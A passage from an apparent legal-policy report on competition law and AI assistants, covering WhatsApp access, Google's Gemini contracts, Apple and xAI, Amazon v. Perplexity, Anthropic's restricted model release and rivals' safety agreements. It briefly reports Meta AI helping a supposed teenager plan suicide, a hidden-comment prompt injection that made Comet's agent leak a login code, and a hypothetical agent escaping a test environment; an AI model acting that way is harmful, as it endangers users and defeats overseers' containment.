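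That reasoning fits Luzia better than OpenAI. Luzia, a start-up that found its audience on WhatsApp, could lose most of it, while ChatGPT has an enormous audience elsewhere. Meta stressed this difference. In a statement carried by ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), it called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free. The Commission could have limited free access to small providers, but then it would have had to decide who counted as small, and Copilot's users on WhatsApp would have lost a choice they used to have.

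The Commission had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. (Its press release mistakenly gives the year as 2009.) WhatsApp is also subject to the Digital Markets Act, but Hausfeld suggests that the urgency may explain why the Commission chose competition law instead.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. Ferrari and Hirst (2026) wrote in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* that the case would test the Commission's rare use of interim measures. An appeal does not suspend an order in the EU unless the court agrees. In 2001, the court suspended a Commission order requiring the data company IMS Health to license its system for reporting medicine sales. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of annual turnover and add daily penalties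 of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* noted after the five-day deadline that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access.

### Meta AI and children

While competition authorities examined who could reach WhatsApp users, others complained about what Meta's assistant told children. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document setting standards for its chatbots, which allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. A US senator opened an inquiry the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month.

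Also in August, the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported on tests of Meta AI that used accounts registered to teenagers. In some conversations the assistant helped the supposed teenager plan suicide or encouraged disordered eating. The group objected that parents could not turn the assistant off. Meta said it was training its systems to avoid such subjects with teenagers. In October it announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters (chatbots with invented personalities) but not the Meta AI assistant. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters but still let them use the assistant. Meta was also among the seven companies that received the FTC's September 2025 orders about companion chatbots.

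The European Commission also has a child-safety case against Meta. In April 2026 it found that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). That case is based on the EU's rules for online content and concerns those two platforms, so it is separate from the WhatsApp case and includes no finding about Meta AI.

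| | Rivals' access to WhatsApp | Meta AI's conversations with children |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Assistant makers, and users who lose a choice | Children and their families |
| What the case must prove | Dominance in messaging, and exclusion that harms competition | Deception, an unfair practice, a defect or a breach of a safety duty |
| Useful evidence | Terms of access, fees, numbers of users before and after the ban | Conversations, test results, internal standards, warnings to parents |
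| What would solve the problem | Access on lawful terms | Safer answers, or a way to keep the assistant from children |

Resolving one case would not resolve the other. If Meta removed its assistant from every teenager's phone, Luzia would still want free access to everyone else's. Giving Luzia that access permanently would not change the answers Meta AI gives a fourteen-year-old. The cases also need different evidence, because a finding that Meta is dominant in messaging would not show that any answer was dangerous, and the Reuters document proves nothing about the market for messaging apps.

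Some evidence could support both competition and safety cases. People can't remove Meta AI from WhatsApp, which is central to the placement claim in Italy and would also help the FTC show that families could not reasonably avoid an injury. Letting people turn the assistant off would partly address both complaints. But opening WhatsApp to rivals may give children access to more assistants. The Commission's order does not examine whether those assistants are safe, and each maker remains responsible for its own product.

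### Google's contracts and Gemini

Meta owned the channel it closed, while Google mostly paid for placement in channels that other companies owned. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion for such placements in 2021, and the contracts covered about half of all searches in the United States. That share is close to Pellan's 48 percent, but Mehta also relied on Google's long dominance and on evidence that rivals lacked the user data they needed to improve.

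The case was about search, and the court had not found that Google monopolized AI assistants. But in April 2025 a Google executive testified that the company was paying Samsung every month to preinstall Gemini on its phones. In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta extended the restrictions to the Gemini app to keep Google from repeating its search strategy with AI. He set out the final terms that December, and they last six years.

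| Practice | Status under the judgment |
|---|---|
| Forbidding a phone maker to carry another company's AI assistant | Barred |
| Licensing Google's app store only to phone makers that install Gemini | Barred |
| Paying for the placement of one Google app only if the partner also places another | Barred |
| Making payments depend on a placement that lasts more than a year | Barred |
| Paying a phone maker to preinstall Gemini or make it the default | Allowed |

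The US government wanted to ban the payments as well. Mehta refused because phone makers and browser companies depended on the money and might have had to raise prices or cut back their products without it. He could still ban the payments if competition does not recover.

If Pellan gave up exclusivity but kept paying to be the default, its contracts could still cover 60 percent of devices. If 80 percent of people still kept the default, the foreclosure estimate would still be 48 percent, even though rivals could now appear on the same phones and try to outbid Pellan every year. A small company may be unable to bid, since it would have to pay for the placement before it had any revenue from the users.

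Google must also give "qualified competitors" a one-time copy of certain information from its web index, and data about how people interact with search results. It does not have to share its advertising data or conversations with Gemini. Qualified competitors can also buy search results from Google for a limited period. An AI company may qualify if it plans to compete in search, which matters because AI assistants often look things up before they answer.

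This remedy creates a product risk of its own, because search records can reveal illnesses, debts and addresses. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from hers. The judgment therefore requires Google to apply privacy protections before it shares data from users. Recipients must meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. A technical committee with experts in privacy, security and AI helps set the conditions.

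The protections also make the data less useful. One way to hide individuals is to leave out searches that only a few people have made, but a small search engine has the least experience with those searches and would benefit most from Google's data on them. The committee has to decide how much usefulness to give up for privacy, so a competition order now depends partly on a judgment about safety.

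Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to delay the data sharing until the appeal was over. The Justice Department and most of the states in the case filed their own appeal in February, after failing to get a sale of Chrome or a ban on payments. The appeals go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which could overturn the finding of monopoly as well as change the remedies, so the terms in the table are worth checking against any ruling there.

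An assistant's ability to compete on a phone depends on more than contracts. It may also need to hear a spoken command or act inside other apps, which the phone's operating system controls. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google, under the Digital Markets Act, to give rival assistants the same access to Android's features as its own AI services. Google has until 1 August 2027 to implement most of these measures, according to Hausfeld. The US judgment lets a phone maker install a rival to Gemini, and the European order is meant to let that rival do what Gemini can do on the phone.

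### ChatGPT's place in the iPhone

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Since December 2024, Apple's voice assistant, Siri, has been able to pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agrees. In August 2025, two of Elon Musk's companies, the social network X and xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Texas.

Their complaint makes two main accusations. The first is that the arrangement is exclusive and gives OpenAI alone a stream of questions from iPhone users, which it can use to improve its product. The second is that Apple disadvantages Grok and X in the App Store by leaving them out of its recommended lists and favoring ChatGPT. The complaint puts Apple's share of US smartphones at 65 percent and ChatGPT's share of AI chatbots at 80 percent or more.

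Those percentages measure the companies' size, so multiplying them would not give the share of the market that the deal closes to Grok. That share depends on how many questions reach ChatGPT through Siri. Suppose that iPhone users ask assistants 100 million questions a day, that 5 million of these reach ChatGPT through Siri, and that people type the rest into apps they chose themselves. Then the deal closes at most 5 percent of iPhone questions to Grok. If 50 million went through Siri, the claim would be far more serious. xAI would also have to show that its lack of access to those questions made Grok a weaker competitor.

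Apple and OpenAI deny that their deal is exclusive, and Apple has said it intends to work with other AI companies. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Siri, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI has exclusive access to the iPhone. The Google deal may not help Grok, since adding a second large partner still leaves xAI without a deal. Musk called the Google deal an unreasonable concentration of power. The Chinese assistant DeepSeek reached the top of the App Store's chart of free apps in January 2025, so Apple's promotion of ChatGPT did not prevent every rival from reaching first place.

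In the autumn of 2025, Judge Mark Pittman declined to dismiss the suit. In a short order, he let the companies exchange evidence but did not rule on whether the accusations were true. Proving them would require Apple's contract with OpenAI, figures on how people use Siri, and records of how Apple ranks and recommends apps.

### Grok and the app stores

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok on X to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images without their consent. On 9 January, three US senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until X had dealt with the problem. Women's groups and other campaigners soon made the same demand. Over the following days, X restricted the image tools to paying subscribers and then blocked some edits of real people. Apple and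 Google kept the apps in their stores that month.

Apple thus faced a lawsuit accusing it of disadvantaging Grok in its store and a campaign criticizing it for carrying Grok at all. Both complaints depend on Apple's control over which apps most iPhone users can install. xAI objects that Apple uses this control to protect a business partner, while the senators objected that Apple failed to use it to protect the people in the photographs.

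Both accusations can be right because they concern different decisions. Apple might have unfairly left Grok out of a list of recommended apps in July 2025, when Grok's image tools were not at issue, and wrongly kept it in the store in January 2026. Apple therefore can't answer the competition claim by pointing to images that people made months after xAI sued, and xAI would still have to answer the complaint about those images even if it showed that Apple favors ChatGPT.

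The legal basis also differs. xAI is suing under antitrust statutes, while the senators relied mainly on the stores' own rules, which prohibit sexual and abusive content. US law places no general duty on an app store to remove an app because people misuse it. A consumer authority might have a deception case if Apple advertised careful checks that it did not make. The senators raised a related point when they wrote that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, including in court, that their stores are safer than direct downloads. Apple uses safety to defend its control of the store in competition cases, so evidence of lax enforcement could also weaken that defense.

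If Apple did remove Grok, a court would want to know how it treated similar apps. Suppose a store finds six apps that can undress people in photographs. If it removes all six, or makes them all disable the function, the makers have little reason to suspect favoritism. If it removes Grok but keeps one that belongs to a partner, the images would still be dangerous, but that would not explain why the store treated the two apps differently. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported dozens of such apps in both stores, and Apple then removed some of them. xAI could use that history to argue that Apple enforces its rules selectively, though the same history could equally show that Apple had been too lenient with everyone.

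Instead of removing Grok, the store could also require xAI to disable one image function, which would protect the people in the photographs and leave the rest of Grok available. This would not affect xAI's claim about Siri, because Grok would still not be available through Siri.

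## When a company says it shut out a rival for safety

A company accused of excluding a rival may reply that the rival's product was dangerous. Wardbook, the invented supplier of patient records software, could say that it keeps other companies' assistants out of its records because they might leak them. It needs this defense only if somebody has already shown that it has market power and that the exclusion harmed competition. An authority or court can then ask five questions:

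1. Is the danger real, and did the company document it?
2. Does the restriction reduce the danger?
3. Does the company apply the same rule to its own product?
4. Would a lighter measure do?
5. Is this the company's decision to make, or a safety regulator's?

No statute lists these questions together. They come from disputes over nail guns, car screens and phones.

### Hilti and the unsafe nails

In the 1980s Hilti was Europe's largest maker of nail guns that use an explosive cartridge, and it sold 70 to 80 percent of the nails that fitted them. Two British companies, Eurofix and Bauco, made competing nails. Hilti refused to sell some customers cartridges unless they also bought its nails, and refused to honor the guarantee on guns used with other nails. In 1987 the European Commission fined Hilti 6 million ecus (the ecu preceded the euro).

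Hilti argued that the competing nails were unsafe and that product liability law required it to protect users. It submitted laboratory reports on corrosion and brittleness. At least two of them were dated January 1989, more than a year after the fine.

In *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the Court of First Instance rejected Hilti's defense that it had shut out rival nail makers for safety, without deciding whether their nails were dangerous. Britain had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, but Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. The court held that a dominant company should not act on its own to eliminate products that it considers, "rightly or wrongly", to be dangerous.

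Hilti argued that going to the authorities would have harmed its competitors more than its own conduct did. The court replied that a justified ban would not have infringed the competitors' legitimate rights. If the authorities had refused a ban, Hilti could hardly have kept making the accusation.

The Commission also argued that Hilti mainly wanted to protect its sales. Hilti had told its sales staff not to put criticism of the competing nails in writing, had never raised safety with the companies that made them, and had not taken basic steps to warn users. The nails raised no safety concern in many uses, so the restriction was too broad even on Hilti's own evidence.

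Instead of a flat refusal, which competitors could do nothing about, Hilti could have set a standard for them to meet. A footnote in the European Commission's decision (1987) quotes a license that let competitors make Hilti's cartridge strips if they took all reasonable precautions to make them safe. In 1987 Hilti also promised to honor its guarantee when customers used other companies' nails "of matching quality".

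The court's answer depends on an authority being able to act. A European company worried about a rival's AI assistant can report it to a market surveillance authority or, for some models, the AI Office. In the United States, no federal agency approves AI models before release, so a company there has a better reason to act alone, though it could still warn the rival and publish its findings.

### Android Auto and the security of a platform

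Hilti tried to control which nails customers used in nail guns they already owned. A company has a stronger safety argument when another company's product would run on its system, as in the Android Auto case about phone apps on car screens.

When the energy company Enel asked Google to admit its charging app to Android Auto, Google replied that only media and messaging apps could run there. Enel pointed out that Google's own navigation apps, Google Maps and Waze, ran there too. According to *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, Google then added navigation to its list of permitted categories and cited users' safety and other technical reasons for refusing Enel's app. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, found that the app created no more risk than Google Maps, and that Google could have managed any risk.

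The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) sets out when security can justify refusing a rival access to a platform. The case concerned Google, which provides templates that outside developers use to adapt their apps to a car's screen. Under the judgment, a dominant company may refuse access if no template exists for that type of app and admitting the app would either compromise the platform's security or integrity or be technically impossible. Otherwise the company must develop a template within a reasonable time, and it may charge an appropriate fee.

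The company must first produce evidence for its justification, and the authority must then show why that evidence is not good enough. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the court did not adopt its advocate general's view that courts should interpret such justifications narrowly. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that ignoring a request for access may itself suggest that the refusal is unjustified.

Italy's highest administrative court applied the ruling in October 2025 and found no convincing justification for Google's refusal. An internal Google document suggested that the refusal was a policy choice rather than a response to a security problem. The court told the AGCM to recalculate its fine of about €102 million, partly because the infringement had ended on 5 April 2021, when Google issued the final template, according to Conventus Law.

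The template shows that Google could admit charging apps safely by 2021, but not that it could have done so when Enel first asked in 2018. A company that needs time to make access safe can say so and give a date. Google instead cited a rule about app categories, but its own apps did not follow that rule.

### Epic v. Apple and security as a selling point

Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020. It objected that iPhone users could get apps only from Apple's store and that apps had to use Apple's payment system for digital purchases. Apple replied that controlling the store let it check every app for malware and fraud.

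The evidence on security was mixed. The head of an Apple anti-fraud team had compared the company's defenses to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight". Apple also let people install software on Macs from outside its store. Its software chief testified that Macs had an unacceptable amount of malware, but the judge noted that he had apparently first given this opinion at trial, and she suspected him of stretching the truth. She still accepted that human reviewers catch some scams that automatic scans miss.

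Apple won the antitrust claims at trial in 2021 and on appeal in 2023. The appeals court counted security and privacy as benefits to competition because some people choose iPhones for them. This argument is weaker when the people in danger are not customers. A store that blocks an AI agent for attacking strangers' computers may be protecting people whose choices don't affect phone sales.

Epic also had to prove that a less restrictive system would be virtually as effective without costing much more. Epic proposed the Mac system, in which Apple scans software that developers then distribute themselves. That system had no human review, and when Epic suggested adding some, it did not explain how Apple would be paid. In an EU dominance case, Apple would have had to produce evidence that its restriction was necessary, so the same facts could lead to a different result.

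Epic did win a claim under California law, and the judge ordered Apple to let developers direct users to other ways of paying. Apple responded with a commission of up to 27 percent on those purchases and a full-screen warning about leaving the app. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. Her ruling quotes an employee who favored the words "external website" in the warning, saying they sounded "scary, so execs will love it". The message suggests that Apple chose the wording to discourage people from leaving, although payment fraud on outside websites is a real danger. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but did not rule out Apple charging some commission.

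### How much danger a ban removes

When a company blocks a rival, many customers move to the company's own product, which carries risks too. Suppose hospitals put 10 million summaries a year through outside assistants, which leak patient data in 3 of every million. Wardbook's own assistant leaks data in 2 of every million. If Wardbook blocks the others and the hospitals all switch to its assistant:

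before the ban: 10 × 3 = 30 leaks a year

after the ban: 10 × 2 = 20 leaks a year

Wardbook could truthfully say that the blocked assistants caused 30 leaks, but the ban prevents only 10. If its own assistant were no safer than the others, the ban would prevent none.

Suppose Wardbook instead admits any assistant that passes a security test, and this lowers the outside rate to 2.2 per million, leaving 22 leaks a year. The test prevents 8 leaks and the ban prevents 10, so Wardbook would have to justify removing every competitor to prevent 2 more.

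### The exceptions in the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts the burden of justification on the platform from the start, without requiring the Commission to prove dominance or harm to competition in each case. Under Article 6(7), a company designated as a gatekeeper must give outside developers free access to the operating system features that its own services use. It may still take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of the system, provided it justifies them. Article 6(4) has a similar exception for outside apps and app stores, and also allows measures that help users protect their own security.

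The Commission has had to apply Article 6(7) to AI assistants on Android phones. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says the work began in January 2026 and covered 11 features. It led to the July order described earlier.

The final order gives Google more control than the Commission's April draft did. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), which counts the features differently, reports that 12 of the original 13 remain covered but that 5 are now restricted. An assistant needs certification to use those 5, and Google runs the certification.

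Certification is a lighter measure than a ban, and there are good reasons to check an assistant before it can, for example, act inside a banking app. But *Keeping the Gate* objects that the scheme gives Google back some of the discretion the draft had removed. Google would examine products that compete with Gemini. If it rejects an assistant, the Commission could ask whether Gemini would have passed the same test and whether Google told the developer what to fix.

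### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

In 2025 the start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that can shop for its user. The agent takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short text that identifies the visiting software to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the agent and so let Amazon block it.

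Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a federal computer-hacking law and a similar California law, so this is not a competition case, although Perplexity has made a competition argument in it. A headline in Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) summarizes Perplexity's appeal as a claim that Amazon's ban "aims to stifle AI rivals". Perplexity's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel write that the company accused Amazon of putting its own business model above users' convenience.

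On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from shopping in Amazon's store, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The appeals court put that order on hold about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, so the ban never took effect.

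On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order and sent the case back. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer. On the evidence so far, he wrote, the user did so with the agent as a tool, and Perplexity did not. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

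The court then considered Amazon's security evidence, because a temporary order also requires a likelihood of irreparable harm. Amazon said several researchers had confirmed the risks. Perplexity replied that it had dealt with them and that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and it was not Amazon. Smith called the argument weak but accepted that the expert's statement gave it some support.

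The danger was real. In August 2025 the browser company Brave showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet's agent read a user's email and pass on a login code. But Amazon had difficulty connecting such attacks to its own store. Logs of compromised Amazon accounts, or a repeatable test on a copy of its checkout page, would have supported its case far better than another general warning about AI browsers.

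Amazon also complained that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method. Like Hilti's claim that the competing nails were inferior, this complaint is about quality, much of which customers can judge for themselves. It makes security seem less likely to have been Amazon's only reason.

If Perplexity brought a competition case, a court would want to know how Amazon runs its own agents. Since 2025 Amazon has offered "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products for customers from other companies' websites, and some small retailers have complained that Amazon included their products without asking. Amazon says businesses can opt out. If its agent identifies itself and leaves when told to, Amazon can say it asks the same of Perplexity.

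As a lighter measure, Amazon could admit agents that identify themselves, but require the user to confirm each purchase and prevent the agent from changing passwords or payment details. Perplexity has a reason not to identify its agent if Amazon will use the identification only to block it, so Amazon would have to promise access to agents that follow the rules.

The August ruling leaves Amazon other options. Smith limited it to the meaning of "access" on these facts, and according to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the result but warns that Perplexity might still face other claims. In comments on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users.

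### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted releases

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing.

| Term | At launch |
|---|---|
| Named partners | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks |
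| Other users | More than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software |
| Purpose | Finding and repairing security flaws |
| Price | Up to $100 million of free use across the program, then $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produces |
| Reporting | Partners share what they learn where they can; Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days |

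Anthropic said it restricted the model's release because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers with the same model could exploit such flaws before anyone repaired them, so a restricted release would give defenders a head start.

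Outside evidence supported the claim of danger. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

It is less clear how much the restriction reduced that danger. The security company AISLE reported that small, openly available models could recognize some of the same flaws when researchers showed them the relevant code. Finding a flaw in millions of lines of code is much harder, so AISLE's result weakens the case for restriction but doesn't refute it. Bloomberg also reported in April that a few unauthorized people had gained access to the model through a contractor's systems, though a restriction can still delay most attackers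 even if a few people get around it.

The competition objection is that Anthropic decided who would get a valuable tool. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had access, sell security services, and a small competitor without the model might lose customers to them. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Restricting access also made it harder for other developers to copy the model by training on its answers, and limited demand for a model that was expensive to run. Anthropic could have had these commercial reasons and still been right about the danger.

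A complainant in a competition case would struggle to show that Anthropic is dominant. Its share of business use, in the estimate cited earlier, is below the level usually needed to show dominance under EU law. The complainant might propose a narrower market for models that can find serious flaws without help, but Anthropic's lead there might not have lasted, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, to approved users a week after Anthropic's announcement. The partners also included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, and a company trying to shut out its main rivals would be unlikely to give them its best model.

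Anthropic could have more trouble with the question about equal treatment, because it sells its own tool for finding flaws in code. If it put its Mythos model into that tool while refusing the model to makers of competing tools, it would have to explain why its own customers were safer users than its competitors' customers.

A lighter measure might have been possible, since OpenAI invited security workers to prove their identity and apply for access, and planned to admit thousands of them. A small security company can prepare to meet published conditions but can do little to get an invitation. Anthropic used filters and a verification program for Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that it released to the public later in April. To know whether those safeguards would have been enough for Mythos, Anthropic would have to measure how often attackers could get past the filters.

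No US regulator had the legal power to approve or refuse the release. Late in April, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials, partly for security reasons, opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organizations. An excluded company might then have had a complaint against the government as well as Anthropic. Informal pressure from officials does not normally excuse conduct that breaks antitrust law, so Anthropic would still have needed its own evidence of a safety reason.

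### Pretexts and missing records

A false safety reason often appears late. Suppose Wardbook's sales director writes in January that hospitals are choosing other assistants, and Wardbook blocks those assistants in February. It tells their makers that the connection is "no longer supported", and mentions patient safety only in June, after one maker complains to a competition authority. Wardbook then hires a laboratory to look for leaks. Any it finds cannot have been Wardbook's reason for blocking the assistants in February.

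A company may change its explanation honestly, for example because the first reply to a developer came from a support worker who did not know about the security team's investigation. Meta gave technical reasons for keeping AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and an authority could test those reasons by asking for capacity records from before the ban. The authority would also need to find out whether engineers were discussing the danger before anyone discussed the competitor.

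An honest company can also lose a competition case. Suppose a Wardbook engineer discovers in March that an outside assistant shows a patient's records to the wrong doctor. She tells her manager by phone, and Wardbook blocks the assistant that afternoon. Nobody writes a report or tells the assistant's maker, and the system deletes its logs after 90 days. The maker finds and fixes the fault on its own in May, then complains in October that the assistant is still blocked. When Wardbook repeats the test, the assistant passes.

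Wardbook was right to block the assistant in March, but by October it can't prove that the danger existed then or exists now. A dated test result and a copy of the logs would have supported the original decision. A message to the maker describing the fault and offering to retest after repairs would have shown that Wardbook wanted the fault fixed. It would probably also have led Wardbook to end the block in May, when there was no longer a safety reason for it.

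## Safety agreements between rival developers

Wardbook decided on its own to block other companies' assistants. Competition law is stricter when rivals make such a decision together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty cover agreements between competitors even if none of them is dominant.

Some of the cooperation that frontier developers want for safety reasons is harmless to competition, but some closely resembles a cartel. In the United States, the outcome of a case depends largely on whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason, because only the rule of reason lets the developers justify their agreement.

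### Kinds of cooperation, ranked by risk

The table runs from the lowest competition risk to the highest and draws mainly on the legal analysis by Felstead.

| Cooperation | How it could harm competition | Probable US test |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of incidents and near misses | Reports may reveal release dates, prices or customers | Rule of reason |
| Testing each other's models | Each company may see what the other is about to sell | Rule of reason |
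| Sharing computing power, or building models for safety tests together | The companies may do less research of their own | Rule of reason |
| Writing common safety standards | Requirements may keep out rivals for no good reason | Rule of reason, if the standard isn't a cover for a cartel |
| Agreeing to delay releases or slow development | Customers wait longer for better products | Per se rule, though some designs have an argument for the rule of reason |
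| Agreeing on minimum prices to pay for safety work, or dividing up customers | Customers pay more or lose a choice | Per se rule |

Incident reports shared between rivals raise the fewest competition concerns when they cover only the incident. If a developer tells rivals that its agent escaped a test environment through a flaw in a common software tool, and describes the repair, they can check their own systems. If it adds that the repair will delay its next model until March, they also learn that they will face no new competition from it before then, and can postpone their own releases or raise prices.

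In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead would like such exercises to include unreleased models, since testing a public model finds dangers only after people have started using it. Testing unreleased models would show each company the other's next product, but an outside evaluator could run the tests and pass on only the safety results.

A short delay in release can be a legitimate part of a joint test. If two developers agree to test each other's models for two weeks and not to release them until the tests are over, a court would probably apply the rule of reason to the whole agreement, because the delay helps the test work. An agreement to wait six months after a two-week test would be much harder to defend.

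An agreement to pause development is the hardest case. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer would stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then stop work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and certain safety thresholds have been met. Felstead compares four versions of the scheme.

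| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any of them finds a dangerous model | High, because it limits what competitors supply |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Substantial, but an independent auditor and objective tests help the case for the rule of reason |
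| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation orders the pause | None, because the companies are obeying the law |

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a contractual pause works only if developers commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and penalize anyone who leaves. A plaintiff would use those same facts to prove an unlawful agreement. A developer that paused alone would avoid the legal risk but would mostly lose its place to a competitor.

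A developer's unilateral commitment can be very close to an agreement with a rival. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival project and start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but Felstead notes that the other developer would presumably have to consent to the help. The two might then have an agreement between competitors to limit output.

### The safety argument in Professional Engineers

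The main US precedent on safety as a defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from bidding against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee, and if they could not agree on a fee, the client had to drop that engineer before asking another.

The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society replied that engineers who compete on price will be tempted to do inferior work, and that badly designed buildings and bridges kill people. The trial court rejected this defense without deciding whether price competition would have that effect.

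The Supreme Court agreed that it did not matter. Justice John Paul Stevens called the society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better goods and services, including safer ones. A court applying the rule of reason may not reopen that decision, so an industry that needs an exception has to ask Congress for one.

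Read broadly, the judgment would prevent a court from ever weighing safety against lost competition. One of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks it arguably does. A narrower reading is that it bars only the claim that competition itself is dangerous. Several points favor the narrower reading:

- In a footnote, the court mentioned with approval lower-court decisions that upheld safety-related limits on how companies market a product, if those limits had no anticompetitive effect and protected the public.
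- It also said that professional ethical rules may regulate and promote competition, in which case they can pass the rule of reason.
- In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), a federal appeals court let doctors who had boycotted chiropractors argue that they were protecting patients. The doctors had to show that their concern was genuine, objectively reasonable and the main reason for the boycott, and that nothing less restrictive would do. They eventually lost because they could not show all of this.
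- In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court said that a dentists' group might help competition by restricting advertisements that patients could not easily check. It required a fuller analysis before anyone condemned the restrictions.

The dentists' case is useful to AI developers because users can't easily check how safe an assistant is either. Developers could defend an agreement to publish the same safety tests in the same format without arguing that competition is bad, because the agreement would let customers compare their products and would probably increase competition on safety.

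An agreement to slow down is different because its usual justification, as in the racing model, is that rivalry pushes developers to take risks, which is close to the engineers' argument about price bids. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A court might therefore look more favorably on a pause that depended on test results. But finding out would take years of litigation, which a company's lawyer would have to recommend.

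### Safety standards that kept rivals out

Common standards usually pass the rule of reason, but competitors have misused them. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, had developed a version with a time delay and won an important customer.

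A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice chairman of the committee responsible for that part of the society's boiler safety code. The company helped word a question about time delays and arranged for someone to send it to the society. The committee's chairman, who had been consulted on the question, drafted an answer suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the answer to customers. Hydrolevel later went out of business. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing, because the officials had acted with its apparent authority.

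In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires wanted to keep plastic tubing out of a widely used model code for electrical safety. They argued that plastic could give off poisonous fumes in a fire. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that writes the code and attend the 1980 meeting where it would vote. The association rejected the plastic tubing by 394 votes to 390.

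Lobbying a government is generally exempt from antitrust law, but the court held that packing a private association's meeting was not, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's code. The steel makers had broken none of the association's rules. They were free to present evidence that plastic was dangerous, as perhaps it sometimes was, but not to win the vote by filling the meeting with people who had an economic interest in the result.

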